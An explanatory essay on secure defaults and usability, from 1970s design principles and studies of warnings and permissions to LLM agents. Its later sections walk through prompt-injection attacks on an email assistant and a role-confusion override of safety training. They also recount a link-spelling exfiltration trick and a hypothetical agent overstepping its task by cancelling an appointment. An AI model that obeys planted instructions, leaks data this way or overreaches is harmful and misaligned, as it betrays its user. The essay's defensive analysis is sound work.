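# Secure defaults and usability for non-expert users of LLM-based tools

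## What does "secure by default" mean, and for whom?

A secure default is the protective behaviour a product has before its user changes any setting. Examples include a phone that locks itself after a minute of inactivity and a browser that blocks known scam pages. Secure defaults matter most to non-expert users, meaning people without professional training in software or security. This includes many highly educated people, such as most surgeons and tax lawyers.

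A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes in text and produces text in reply. An LLM-based tool is any product that uses such a model to interpret the user's request. Some of these tools only answer questions. Others read a user's mail, spend their money or delete their files, and in those tools a bad default can do much more harm than a wrong answer.

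OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The number of distinct people is probably lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers, which counted signed-in users by login and everyone else by browser cookie. A person who has two accounts or clears her cookies can be counted twice. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the overlap, but even if it is large, there would still be hundreds of millions of users, and few of them can have had any security training.

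### Four principles from 1975

Most of the vocabulary for this problem is half a century old. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out eight design principles that security courses still teach. They presented the principles as lessons from experience because nobody had a method for building a large system without security flaws. To prevent all unauthorised use, a designer has to anticipate every possible threat, and can never be sure of having done so. Four of the eight principles apply directly to users who keep the default settings.

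Under the principle of *fail-safe defaults*, a system refuses access unless somebody has specifically granted it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which nobody can enter from the street and people inside may use only in an emergency. The argument for the principle is that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If a designer lists what to allow and forgets an item, a legitimate user is refused and complains, and somebody corrects the list. If the designer instead lists what to forbid and forgets an item, ordinary use rarely exposes the gap, so it can stay open until someone looks for it.

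*Least privilege* means that every program and every user has only the powers the job requires. A house cleaner gets a key to the front door but not the combination to the safe. The principle limits damage from accidents as well as attacks, which is much of its appeal for software that makes mistakes. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a user who wants a five-day trip to Paris for at most $2,000. The system it describes writes a policy for that one task, listing the tools the task may use, including flight search, hotel search and retrieval of the user's default payment card.

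*Complete mediation* means checking permission on every access. A hotel-room lock reads the card each time, so a guest who has checked out cannot get back in. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the person's authority may have changed since. An "always allow" button stores an earlier approval in the same way.

*Psychological acceptability* is the principle that most directly concerns non-expert users. Protection should be easy enough that people routinely apply it correctly, and it should match how they already think about what they want to protect. Saltzer and Schroeder predict that a person who must translate "my sister may see these photos" into a table of access codes will make mistakes. The programmers who usually design such tables may find them easy.

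This last principle is in tension with the other three. Refusals and repeated checks take up the user's time, and Zhang and colleagues note that people tend to disable or never adopt mechanisms that burden them too much. They recall Robert Morris's joke that computer security has three rules: do not own a computer, do not power it on, and do not use one. Similarly, an assistant that refuses every request is secure by default but useless.

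### Who depends on the default

"Default" has two easily confused meanings here. In everyday speech it means a setting's initial value. For Saltzer and Schroeder it means what the system does when no rule covers the case. A product can ship with every setting at its most cautious value and still behave badly in a situation its designers didn't anticipate, because no setting covers it.

Users who open the settings can fix a poor default, but those who never do keep it for as long as they use the product, so for them the default is the entire security policy. Employees often have a specialist who can override the vendor's defaults for them. OpenAI's help page *Getting started with your dot* describes such an arrangement for dots, the company's assistants that carry out tasks on their own. In eligible corporate, educational and healthcare workspaces, dots became available by default on November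 18, 2026, unless the workspace's administrator opted out. Home subscribers are responsible for these choices themselves, whether or not they know it.

No single default suits everybody, however. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) give the example of a vendor's rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines' websites. The rule would obstruct a traveller who books through a small specialist agency, and it would share too much for someone who doesn't want her passport number sent anywhere. Michael and Roesner call such a policy "product-level", since it applies to all users alike, and argue that agents also need "user-level" policies that fit the individual. That is a fair demand, but it gives some of the work back to users who were never going to open the settings.

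Edwards, Poole and Stoll raised an older version of this worry in *Security Automation Considered Harmful?*, well before LLM-based tools existed. They observed that a view of end users as the weakest link in security had encouraged researchers and companies to move decisions from users to software or remote services. They granted that automation could help but questioned how far. A default is also a decision that somebody else has made, usually with less knowledge of the user's circumstances than the user has, though the user lacks knowledge of the threat.

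### How an agent acts

An agent is an LLM-based tool that can take actions such as sending mail, buying things, deleting files or running commands. Michael and Roesner use a definition in which an agent combines an LLM with non-AI components to call and execute external tools. The non-AI components carry out the actions, because the model alone can only produce text. The model and these components work together in a loop.

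1. The surrounding software assembles a text for the model. It contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools, such as "search mail" or "send message", with a description of each.
2. The model produces text in return. This may be an answer for the user, or it may be a *tool call*, which is one concrete action that the agent asks the surrounding software to carry out, complete with details such as the recipient and wording of a message.
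3. The software reads the tool call, applies whatever checks its makers have built, and executes the action through the accounts the user has connected.
4. The software adds the result (say, the text of three emails) to what the model has already received. The loop then goes back to step 2, and it ends when the model produces a final answer.

For an agent, complete mediation means checking every action between its proposal in step 2 and its execution in step 3. Step 4 brings in text that strangers may have written. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker plants text in material the model reads, such as an email or web page, and the model treats that text as an instruction.

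Two more terms have precursors in the 1975 paper. A *permission prompt* is a dialog that asks the user to allow or refuse one action. Its precursor in Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary is "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed. A *sandbox* is a boundary, enforced by the operating system or the program's runtime environment, that limits which files, accounts and network addresses the program can reach. The corresponding entry is "confinement", which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring it cannot release them.

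Agents of this kind are now consumer products. OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, published in September 2026, describes dots as "always-on agents". The company includes them in its Plus and Pro subscriptions for adults in supported regions. Each dot has its own computer and works through the apps the user connects. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings and arranging travel among their intended jobs.

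### An inbox and a ride to the airport

Ruth, an invented user whose case illustrates the later arguments, teaches at a primary school and has no technical background. She has connected an assistant to her email, her calendar and a ride-booking account that stores her bank card details, and she has never opened the assistant's settings. On Thursday evening she asks it to read her inbox, answer an invitation and book a ride to the airport for her flight the next day.

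Ruth's inbox holds about forty unread messages. They include a friend's invitation to a birthday lunch, an airline email giving her departure time, and a message from an attacker who has never had access to her accounts and needed only her email address to reach her. The attacker's message looks like a routine travel notice, but part of its text is addressed to the assistant instead of Ruth.

To do what she asked, the assistant has to search her mail, open messages, check her calendar for the day of the lunch, send a reply, and order a car charged to her card. These tool calls are all reasonable for the task, but the same connections would also let the assistant send any message in her inbox to any address, or order a car to somewhere else.

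Zhang and colleagues assume much the same setup. In their threat model, the user and her requests are honest, the agent can send mail, make payments and change the calendar, and the attacker works through the outside services and tools the agent uses.

### Four places for a safeguard

A safeguard for Ruth can sit in four places.

Ruth can make the decision herself, when the assistant shows her a permission prompt before it sends the reply or orders the car. She knows better than any software whether she wants to go to the lunch. But her task involves several actions, and next week's tasks will involve more. Many similar prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which she gives each one less attention.

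Users can decide in advance how a tool should handle a whole class of actions by setting a *standing rule* of allow, ask or never, for instance "never send mail to anyone outside my contacts". A vendor can also ship its own rules, and for a user like Ruth those would be the only ones in force.

A second model, called an *automated reviewer*, can allow or block the agent's actions in place of the user. It can check every tool call without tiring her. Its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it allows, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks.

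The safeguard can also be a hard technical limit, such as a sandbox or a ride-booking connection that cannot spend more than $100, whatever the agent requests. Such a limit does not depend on anyone's judgment at the moment of action, but someone must set the amount beforehand, and a long ride to an airport may cost more than $100.

These places are less separate than the list suggests, mainly because a rule does nothing until something enforces it. Michael and Roesner therefore treat how a user states a policy separately from how the system enforces it. Ordinary code can enforce Ruth's rule about her contacts by comparing addresses, with the same result every time. A rule such as "don't share anything embarrassing" needs a model or a person to interpret it, so it is only as dependable as the interpreter.

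The four also have to cope with both the attacker's email and *overreach*, an action by the agent that goes beyond what the user's task authorised, with or without an attacker. If the assistant accepts the lunch invitation and, on its own initiative, cancels a dentist's appointment that clashes with it, Ruth loses her appointment even though nobody attacked her. Saltzer and Schroeder thought mechanisms that reduce accidents were often essential, but that a mechanism somebody can deliberately bypass has little value as protection against an attack. A reviewer that catches nearly all of an agent's accidental errors might therefore still fail against an email written to get past it.

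A product can use all four places at once. Zhang and colleagues recommend layering security measures because no current measure for LLM agents comes with a formal guarantee. OpenAI takes a layered approach with dots. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a protected workspace for each dot, a separate check before a dot acts, and "Custom Rules" that let users set their preferences. The company's launch announcement also lists user approvals. The Custom Rules help only users who write them.

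## What worked in ordinary software, and what failed?

Software makers tried two of these safeguards long before LLM-based tools existed. For years, they used prompts in browsers, phones and email programs to ask untrained people to make security decisions. Researchers measured how often people noticed, understood and acted on these prompts. The prompts mostly worked poorly, although browser warnings did better than their reputation suggested. Later, some of the same companies stopped asking and built the protection into the product, and several of these built-in protections worked very well.

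### Encryption that depended on the user

PGP 5.0, an email encryption program from the late 1990s, looked easy to use but relied on an idea that was hard to grasp. Its buttons had pictures of envelopes and quill pens, and it was marketed as making complex cryptography accessible to novices. But PGP keys don't work like metal keys. Each user has a public key, which she gives to everyone so they can lock the messages they send her, and a private key, which she keeps to unlock them. To write to a colleague, she therefore needs the colleague's public key, not her own.

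In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) tested the encryption program PGP 5.0 on twelve experienced email users, including a medical student, graphic artists and some programmers. None could explain the difference between public-key and private-key cryptography beforehand. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send a secret itinerary to five team members, signed and encrypted. Four succeeded. Three sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them apparently believed that the program had encrypted it. Seven participants encrypted messages with only their own public keys, so their teammates couldn't read them.

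Whitten and Tygar traced such failures to properties of security itself. The "unmotivated user property" is that people sit down to send email or browse the web and hope that something is protecting them meanwhile. The "barn door property" is that a secret exposed even briefly may already be in an attacker's hands, so correcting the mistake afterwards doesn't help. They also pointed out that the right security settings depend on what the user really wants. Only the user knows that, so software can't do much to check her choices for errors.

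That study had only twelve participants, but a test of a newer PGP program, Mailvelope, went no better about fifteen years later. Nine of the ten pairs of participants failed to exchange encrypted mail, and BuzzFeed News reported that only one of the nine managed to exchange public keys. One participant said they would have given up after five minutes and called instead.

Another tool, Private WebMail, managed the keys itself. Its developers compared a version that encrypted messages automatically with one in which users encrypted them manually, and the two did equally well on usability, understanding and avoiding mistakes. People can apparently handle the decision to protect a message, and they probably failed with PGP because they also had to manage keys.

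### Permission lists that few people read

In 2011 an Android phone showed a list of permissions before it installed an app, with entries such as "Read contact data" and "Full Internet access". The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether anyone used this list (*Android Permissions*, 2012). They surveyed 308 Android users online, and they watched and interviewed 25 others, who installed apps on their own phones in a coffee shop without knowing that the interviewers studied security.

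In each study, about 17% of people looked at the permissions. In the coffee shop, the researchers could classify the attention of 24 people. Four looked at the list of permissions, ten knew about it but ignored it, and ten had never noticed it. Three of those who ignored it said they used to look but had stopped.

Few people understood the list either. Only eight of 302 survey respondents answered all three of their multiple-choice questions correctly. An answer counted as correct only if the respondent ticked every correct option and no wrong one, and about half of all answers included at least one correct option. Some errors came from the design of the screen. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of people thought it let an app charge their credit card, nearly as many as the 35% who knew it let the app place calls. Even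 the researchers made a mistake when they wrote a question assuming that the camera permission did not cover stored photos. They then discovered that any app could view or edit the photo library without any permission.

A fifth of the interviewees knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well. Felt and colleagues suggested that this minority might protect everyone else through user reviews, which 22 of the 25 interviewees consulted when choosing an app. That could work when everyone installs the same app and it behaves the same way for all of them.

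Android later replaced the list with prompts that appear when an app first needs a permission. Better timing doesn't guarantee understanding, and a study of augmented-reality headsets found similar problems. In *User Comprehension and Comfort with Eye-Tracking and Hand-Tracking Permissions in Augmented Reality* (2025), Cheng, Sim and colleagues showed screenshots of permission screens to 280 people who had never used such a headset. Each participant saw the screens of one headset, made by Apple, Meta or Microsoft, with the company's name removed. They judged statements about what the headset could do and what happened to the data, and could answer "I don't know".

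Participants did moderately well on questions about what the sensors were for, with 53% correct for eye tracking and 58% for hand tracking, but worse on privacy, with 32% and 30%. Much of the shortfall came from participants saying they didn't know. For example, 35% of those who saw the screens from Meta's headset knew it could send hand-tracking data to a company server, while 57% said they didn't know.

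Participants felt more comfortable with eye tracking on Meta's headset than on Apple's, even though Meta stored data about the wearer's gaze on its servers and Apple withheld such data from apps and from itself. Meta asked permission and explained the feature, while Apple switched it on by default. People who felt better informed also tended to feel more comfortable (a correlation of about 0.6), whether or not they had understood the feature. A company may therefore gain more trust by explaining a weak protection than by providing a strong one without explaining it.

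### Browser warnings did better than expected

In early laboratory studies, most participants clicked through browser warnings. In 2006, 15 of 22 participants did so without reading the warning, and only one could later describe its content. In studies from 2009, between 55% and 100% of participants continued past the warning, depending on the browser and the site. But people behave differently in a laboratory. When researchers repeated one of those experiments, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

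In 2013 researchers studied usage reports that some Chrome and Firefox users had agreed to send to the browsers' makers. The reports covered 25.4 million warnings of three kinds. Malware warnings concern sites that may infect the computer, and phishing warnings concern sites that imitate others to steal passwords. An SSL warning means the browser can't confirm that it has a secure connection to the genuine site. The cause may be an impostor, or a site owner who forgot to renew a certificate, the digital document used to verify the site's identity. The table gives the click-through rates, the share of warnings after which the user went on to the site.

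| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings, and the researchers concluded that warnings can be effective. The data came only from people who had agreed to share it, and the Firefox SSL figure came from users of a test version. Still, people ignored the warnings far less often than laboratory studies had suggested.

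Clicking through a warning can also be reasonable. According to earlier research, about 20% of the thousand most popular encrypted sites triggered false SSL warnings because their owners had set them up badly. Someone who ignores a warning about a site she visits every week is usually right. But a true warning looks the same as the false ones she has learned to ignore.

Several common design ideas made little difference. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users clicked through more often. People rarely followed links to further explanation. They clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings, and nobody in the Firefox data opened "Technical Details". Technical skill didn't reliably make people more careful either. Users of Linux and of early test versions of the browsers, who probably know more about computers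 than most people, clicked through several of the warnings more often than others did.

The look of a warning did affect whether people followed it. Google redesigned Chrome's SSL warning with visual cues that steered people towards the safe choice, and the share who followed the advice rose by nearly 30 percentage points. The designers also wanted people to understand the threat, but they judged that their warning failed to achieve this. Chrome adopted the design anyway. In effect, the new warning offered a recommended default, which many people followed without knowing why.

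### What repetition does to attention

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, and the browser data fit this pattern. Chrome's most common SSL error was an untrusted issuer, meaning that the browser did not recognise whoever had vouched for the site. Users went through 82% of those warnings, compared with 57% of warnings about expired certificates. They also went through them faster, with about half gone within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Other explanations are possible. For example, an expired certificate on a familiar site may surprise people more.

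Researchers at Brigham Young University found more direct evidence by tracking blood flow in people's brains while repeatedly showing them security warnings. Activity in the regions that process vision fell sharply the second time a person saw a warning and kept falling with further repetition. This suggests that people had begun to rely on their memory of the warning instead of looking at it again. The drop was smaller when the warning's appearance changed between showings.

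Laboratory scans can't show that people make worse decisions, so members of the group followed up with longer experiments. When they scanned people on five successive days, attention partly recovered between sessions, but not enough to offset the loss. They also ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings while installing apps on their phones. People heeded the warnings less as the weeks passed, and again the decline was slower for those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Varying the appearance therefore delays the problem, but designers will eventually run out of new variations.

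Habituation also spreads between messages that look alike. *How to Ask For Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) cites evidence that people who have learned to click past licence agreements also click past screens that look similar. Attackers can exploit such habits. In a 2010 experiment cited in Felt and colleagues' slides, 95% of participants consented to fake versions of the Windows dialog that asks for consent before a program changes the system. Felt and colleagues recommend treating users' attention as a limited resource shared by all applications, and using it only for permissions with severe consequences.

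### Protections that stopped asking

Encryption was too hard for PGP's users, but it now protects nearly all web browsing, and hardly anyone notices. When a browser connects to a site over HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, the two computers exchange and check keys automatically, so visitors don't have to change any settings. Site owners used to pay for certificates and install them by hand. From 2015 the non-profit service Let's Encrypt issued them free and automatically, and browsers began to label unencrypted sites as "not secure". By Google's count, fewer than half of the pages opened in Chrome in early 2015 used HTTPS, and by 2020 more than 90% did. However, HTTPS protects only the connection, and a phishing site can also have a valid certificate.

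Automatic updates had a similarly large effect. A security fix helps only the people who install it. In 2009, researchers used Google's server logs to measure how quickly people moved to new browser versions. Within three weeks of a release, about 97% of active Chrome users had the new version, which Chrome installed silently. The figure was about 85% for Firefox, which involved the user more, and about 24% for Opera, whose users had to reinstall the whole browser. Differences between the browsers' users may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

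A secure default can fail if attackers can persuade users to override it, as happened with macros in Microsoft Office. A macro is a small program inside a document that can automate a spreadsheet or install malware. Office used to disable macros but show a button that enabled them, so attackers wrote documents that told the reader to press it. In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet and remove the one-click button. Office can recognise these files without asking the user because Windows already marks them.

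The security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of attachments with macros fell by about two thirds between October 2021 and June 2022. Microsoft hadn't finished introducing the default block by then, so attackers were partly responding to its announcement and to an earlier restriction on an older type of macro. The default closed an easy and popular route, but the two-thirds fall overstates the gain in safety because attackers moved to other methods, such as disk-image files and shortcuts, which became much more common in the same period.

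The effect of app sandboxes is harder to measure, because we have no comparable decade of smartphones without them, but they made a large change to what programs can access. On a traditional desktop computer, an installed program can read all of the user's files. Phones run each app in isolation, and browsers keep websites from reading one another's data. An isolated app can't do much harm with the user's photos, but it also can't edit them, so designers needed a way to give apps selective access.

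### The file picker

In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues proposed treating something the user does anyway as permission. File pickers, the windows in which people choose a document to open or upload, already worked this way in some systems. The researchers extended the idea to cameras, location, the clipboard and other resources, and built a prototype.

Suppose Ruth, the teacher from the earlier example, wants to add one photo from a class trip to a newsletter app. The app starts with no access to her photos. The prototype would handle this as follows.

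1. The newsletter app reserves a space on its screen for a "Choose content" button. A trusted part of the system draws the button, and the app can neither alter it nor press it. The button stays inactive until it has been fully visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds, so that an app can't slip it under Ruth's finger as she taps something else.
2. Ruth presses the button, and the system opens a picker. Each service that stores her photos shows them in its own part of the window. The newsletter app can't see what the picker displays.
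3. Ruth selects a photo. The system knows that the selection came from her physical mouse or touchscreen, because no app can generate input for another.
4. The system obtains that one photo from the service that holds it and hands it to the newsletter app. The app still can't see the rest of her album.

Ruth applies least privilege just by doing the task, without answering a question about permissions. She also has little reason to click without looking, because the wrong click would put the wrong photo in her newsletter.

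Roesner and colleagues checked whether this design matched people's expectations. In a survey of 139 people, the largest group, more than 40%, wrongly believed apps could read copied text only when the user pasted it. In a second survey of 186 people, most thought an app could not use the camera or send a text message before the user pressed the relevant button, and even more thought it should not be able to. Under the design, apps would behave as many people already assumed they did. Men made up over 80% of the second sample, and nearly all participants had used a smartphone, so the result may not hold for everyone.

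The idea also seemed to fit existing software. Of 100 popular Android apps, 91 needed access to such resources only while the user was doing something related. After some redesign, such as letting users schedule regular backups, only five would need permanent access. The researchers also judged that the design would have prevented most of the known browser security flaws they collected involving access to the user's own data and devices, including 36 of 44 in Chrome and 25 of 26 in Firefox. These figures come from the designers' own assessment, and nobody had yet tried the full system on the public.

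A user's gesture can still grant access the user didn't intend. The researchers imagined a noughts-and-crosses game that uses location buttons as its circles, so that each move reveals where the player is. The picker also doesn't control what happens to the photo once the newsletter app has it, so the app can send it anywhere.

### When a question is justified

Some actions have no natural gesture by which a user could grant permission. For example, an app that erases a stolen phone has to act when the owner can't press anything. Felt and colleagues therefore argued that platform designers should choose a granting method for each permission separately, and proposed five questions for them to ask in order.

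1. Can the user undo the action with little effort? If so, grant the permission automatically.
2. If an app abused the permission, would the result be merely annoying? If so, grant it automatically as well.
3. Did the user start the action? If so, build the permission into a control that the system provides, such as a file picker or a send button.
4. Can the user change what the app proposes to do? If so, use a system control here too, for instance a screen on which she can edit a calendar entry before the app adds it.
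5. Must the action work without immediate approval? If not, show a prompt when the app needs the permission. If it must, ask at installation.

Changing the wallpaper passes the first question, and vibrating the phone passes the second. In their view, automatic permissions should leave a trace, so that a user who dislikes her new wallpaper can see which app changed it and restore the old one. A prompt comes late in the order because it interrupts people, and an installation warning comes last because people see so many that they ignore them.

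Felt and colleagues applied the questions to 83 smartphone permissions. By their classification, a system could grant 55% automatically and build 23% into its controls, while 16% needed prompts and 6% needed warnings at installation. They also examined 20 popular free iPhone apps and estimated that a user would see an average of one prompt for every four apps. They called this evaluation preliminary, and it measured the number of interruptions, not whether people made better decisions. The classification also depends on judgments about harm. They based severity on a survey of 3,115 smartphone users, but someone with an abusive partner or a secret to keep may see serious harm in what those users considered an annoyance.

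### What the successes had in common

Felt and colleagues could sort the permissions in advance because there were only 83 of them. Each covers a fixed ability, such as taking a picture, that means much the same in every app. A designer can consider each one carefully and choose a sensible default for millions of people. Android's installation screen drew on a list of similar length, but users had to judge each entry themselves while trying to install an app.

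The successful defaults also gave the computer a test it could apply by itself. A browser can check whether a certificate is valid for the site's address, an updater can check that a new version carries its maker's digital signature, and Office can look for the mark on a downloaded file. None of these tests requires knowing what the user is trying to achieve. The file picker does depend on what the user wants, but the user indicates that by clicking on a particular photo, so the software doesn't have to interpret anything.

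People also lost little by accepting the protection. A website works the same way over HTTPS, and most people never open a document that needs macros. The macro block was a nuisance for some offices, and Microsoft suspended it for a few weeks in July 2022 after complaints. A file's owner can still unblock it through its properties, which takes more effort than the old button and is hard to do by accident.

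Chrome's SSL warnings in 2013 show how much the harm from false alarms can limit what software blocks. Chrome could reliably detect faulty certificates, but so many harmless sites had them that blocking them all would have cut people off from much of the web. Chrome therefore usually let users choose whether to continue, and they did so 70% of the time. For some sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter, Chrome had a built-in record of what a correct connection looked like. A failed check against that record was much more likely to mean an attack, and Chrome did not let users continue. Those cases made up a fifth of all its SSL warnings.

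## Why are safe defaults harder for LLM-based tools?

A browser can reject a bad certificate regardless of why the user wants to visit the site. An assistant that reads a user's email and books rides has no comparable test for most of its actions. It has to infer from ordinary language who is requesting an action and whether the user would want it, and attackers can write text that misleads it. Agents also go beyond their users' wishes when nobody is attacking them.

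### How an email becomes an instruction

If the attacker's email to Ruth worked, the attack would go roughly like this.

1. The software gives the model the developer's instructions, Ruth's request and the list of tools. So far, every word comes from someone entitled to direct the assistant.
2. The model produces a tool call to fetch the unread mail. The software runs it and adds the forty messages to the text. They include the attacker's fake travel notice, with a passage claiming that Ruth wants her booking confirmations copied to a "travel desk" at an outside address.
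3. The software converts all of this into one long sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats the calculation. Ruth's request and the attacker's passage both feed into it.
4. If the attacker's passage has enough influence, the model produces a tool call that forwards the airline's email to the attacker.
5. The software executes the call through Ruth's account. To her mail provider, this looks like any other message from a logged-in customer.
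6. The model goes on to accept the invitation and order the car. Ruth gets what she asked for and has little reason to check her Sent folder.

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, but they can't reliably prioritize instructions by who gave them.

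Products use markers to label the developer's instructions, the user's words and the model's own reasoning, but the markers are also tokens in the sequence. According to Willison's summary, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, found that models seemed to give more weight to a passage's style than to its label. In one example, a user made a forbidden request and mentioned wearing a green shirt. The researchers added a sentence, in the style of the model's private reasoning, claiming that policy allowed such requests from people wearing green. This could override the safety training of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model.

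### Why the database fix doesn't carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. A badly written site pastes a visitor's search text straight into an SQL command, so a visitor who types part of a command can make the database execute it. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with blanks in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database never treats that text as a command, so the fix works even if nobody recognises the attack.

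*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives reasons to doubt that prompt injection will ever have a fix like the one for SQL injection. A database handles commands and stored values differently, so engineers can enforce the difference, but a model only predicts the next token. Developers can train the model to prioritize some passages, mark others as data, or scan for suspicious text, but all these methods try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. Filters for known phrases are especially weak because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

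David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked by someone with less authority into using its own authority for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they can only make attacks on a model rarer and less harmful, and that some uses may be too risky to attempt.

His reasoning shows that models have no built-in separation between instructions and data, but not how closely training can approximate one. He claims only "a good chance" that there will never be a full fix. Designers can also build the separation into the software around the model, though this usually reduces what the tool can do.

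His account of the history of SQL injection is discouraging too. Attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites, and it took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults.

### The lethal trifecta

The harm a planted instruction can do depends on what the tool can reach. Willison's "lethal trifecta" combines access to private data, exposure to content an attacker may control, and a way to send information out. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into collecting private data and sending it away. Ruth's email account alone provides all three, since it holds her private messages, accepts mail from anyone and can send mail to anyone. In Willison's example, an attacker emails an assistant and asks it to forward its user's password-reset messages and then delete them.

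Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. Vendors have usually responded to reported attacks by closing the outward channel, but such channels can be hard to spot. For instance, when a program opens a web address, whoever runs the site sees that address, which can contain stolen text.

Anthropic had limited its Claude chatbot to opening web addresses that the user had typed, a search had returned, or a page it had already opened had contained. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul got around this limit. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and posted a notice in which he asked AI assistants to spell out who their user was by following the links. From the pages the chatbot opened, he learned the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the chatbot from following links on pages it fetches.

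The trifecta describes data theft, but other attacks can work without all three of its conditions. For example, an email could cause Ruth's assistant to delete her messages even if the assistant had no way to send data out.

Willison advises people who connect their own tools to avoid the combination. To follow that advice, Ruth would have to know about the danger and give up an assistant that can both read and answer her mail. Each connection probably looked harmless when she made it.

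### The same action can be right or wrong

Ruth's assistant may have fewer tools than the 83 smartphone permissions that Felt and colleagues sorted, but its "send message" tool can send any text to any address. A browser agent can do even more. Anthropic lists opening web addresses, filling in forms, clicking buttons and downloading files among the actions an attacker might exploit.

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, helps explain why no list of safe actions can solve this. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004 that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its context, and she described those norms with five parameters. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) extends the theory from sharing information to agents' actions in general. The table applies it to two emails that each ask Ruth's assistant for her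 flight number.

| Parameter | Request from the car company | Request from the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sender: who made the request | The company that is driving Ruth | A stranger posing as a travel service |
| Receiver: who gets the result | The driver | The attacker |
| Subject: whose information it is | Ruth | Ruth |
| Information type: what is shared or done | Flight number | Flight number |
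| Transmission principle: what authorises it | Ruth's request for a ride to this flight | Nothing, though the email claims Ruth agreed |

The assistant would use the same tool and information to answer both emails. To choose correctly, it needs to know who actually sent each email and what Ruth's request covers. It must also judge whether the action serves her interests, and an attacker can target that judgment too, for example by claiming that she will miss her flight unless the assistant replies at once.

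Software developers have the same problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about the company's coding agent, notes that uploading code may be routine or a leak, depending on where the code goes.

Detectors that look only at an incoming email miss this kind of context. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause, which either claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply or said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two detectors from Meta were about as accurate as random guessing at telling the versions apart. The test was difficult because neither version contained the kind of wording the detectors were trained to catch, and an email alone can't show what its recipient has authorised.

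Training against injection didn't help either. When the user had asked only for a summary, Meta's Llama 3.3 still replied to about half of the emails, and a version trained to resist injection replied to more than 85%. But the developer's instructions let the models act on verifiable company policy, which may have contributed to the mistake. Llama 3.3 is also old by now, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never made this mistake with the same kind of email.

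### An argument that some attacks will always work

A vendor might tell the assistant never to send flight details to anyone Ruth hasn't named, but that would block the car company. If the vendor instead lets the assistant send them whenever a booking requires it, the attacker can pose as the car company. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue more generally that no fixed policy can stop all attacks based on false context without also blocking some legitimate actions.

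The proof compares a genuine request with an attacker's request that the agent cannot tell apart from it by any check it can make. Since the agent has the same information in both cases, it must act with the same probability, *p*. The attack therefore succeeds with probability *p*, and the agent refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, so an agent that stops 99% of such attacks also refuses 99% of the matching genuine requests.

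The proof is sound, but it depends on such pairs of situations existing, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it doesn't show such pairs will always exist. The assistant could tell the two requests apart if the car company signed its messages cryptographically, if the booking record listed the company's address, or if Ruth answered a question. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that attackers can invent an unlimited range of contexts while each check covers only some of them, and that the ambiguity will grow as agents work with less supervision. Their reply seems plausible to me as a forecast, but it is not part of the proof.

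The argument also doesn't establish how much usefulness would be lost through the refusals. If strangers' emails rarely contain permission that Ruth's assistant needs, it can ignore any claims of permission in them and she will barely notice. An accounts department that receives its approvals by email would lose much more.

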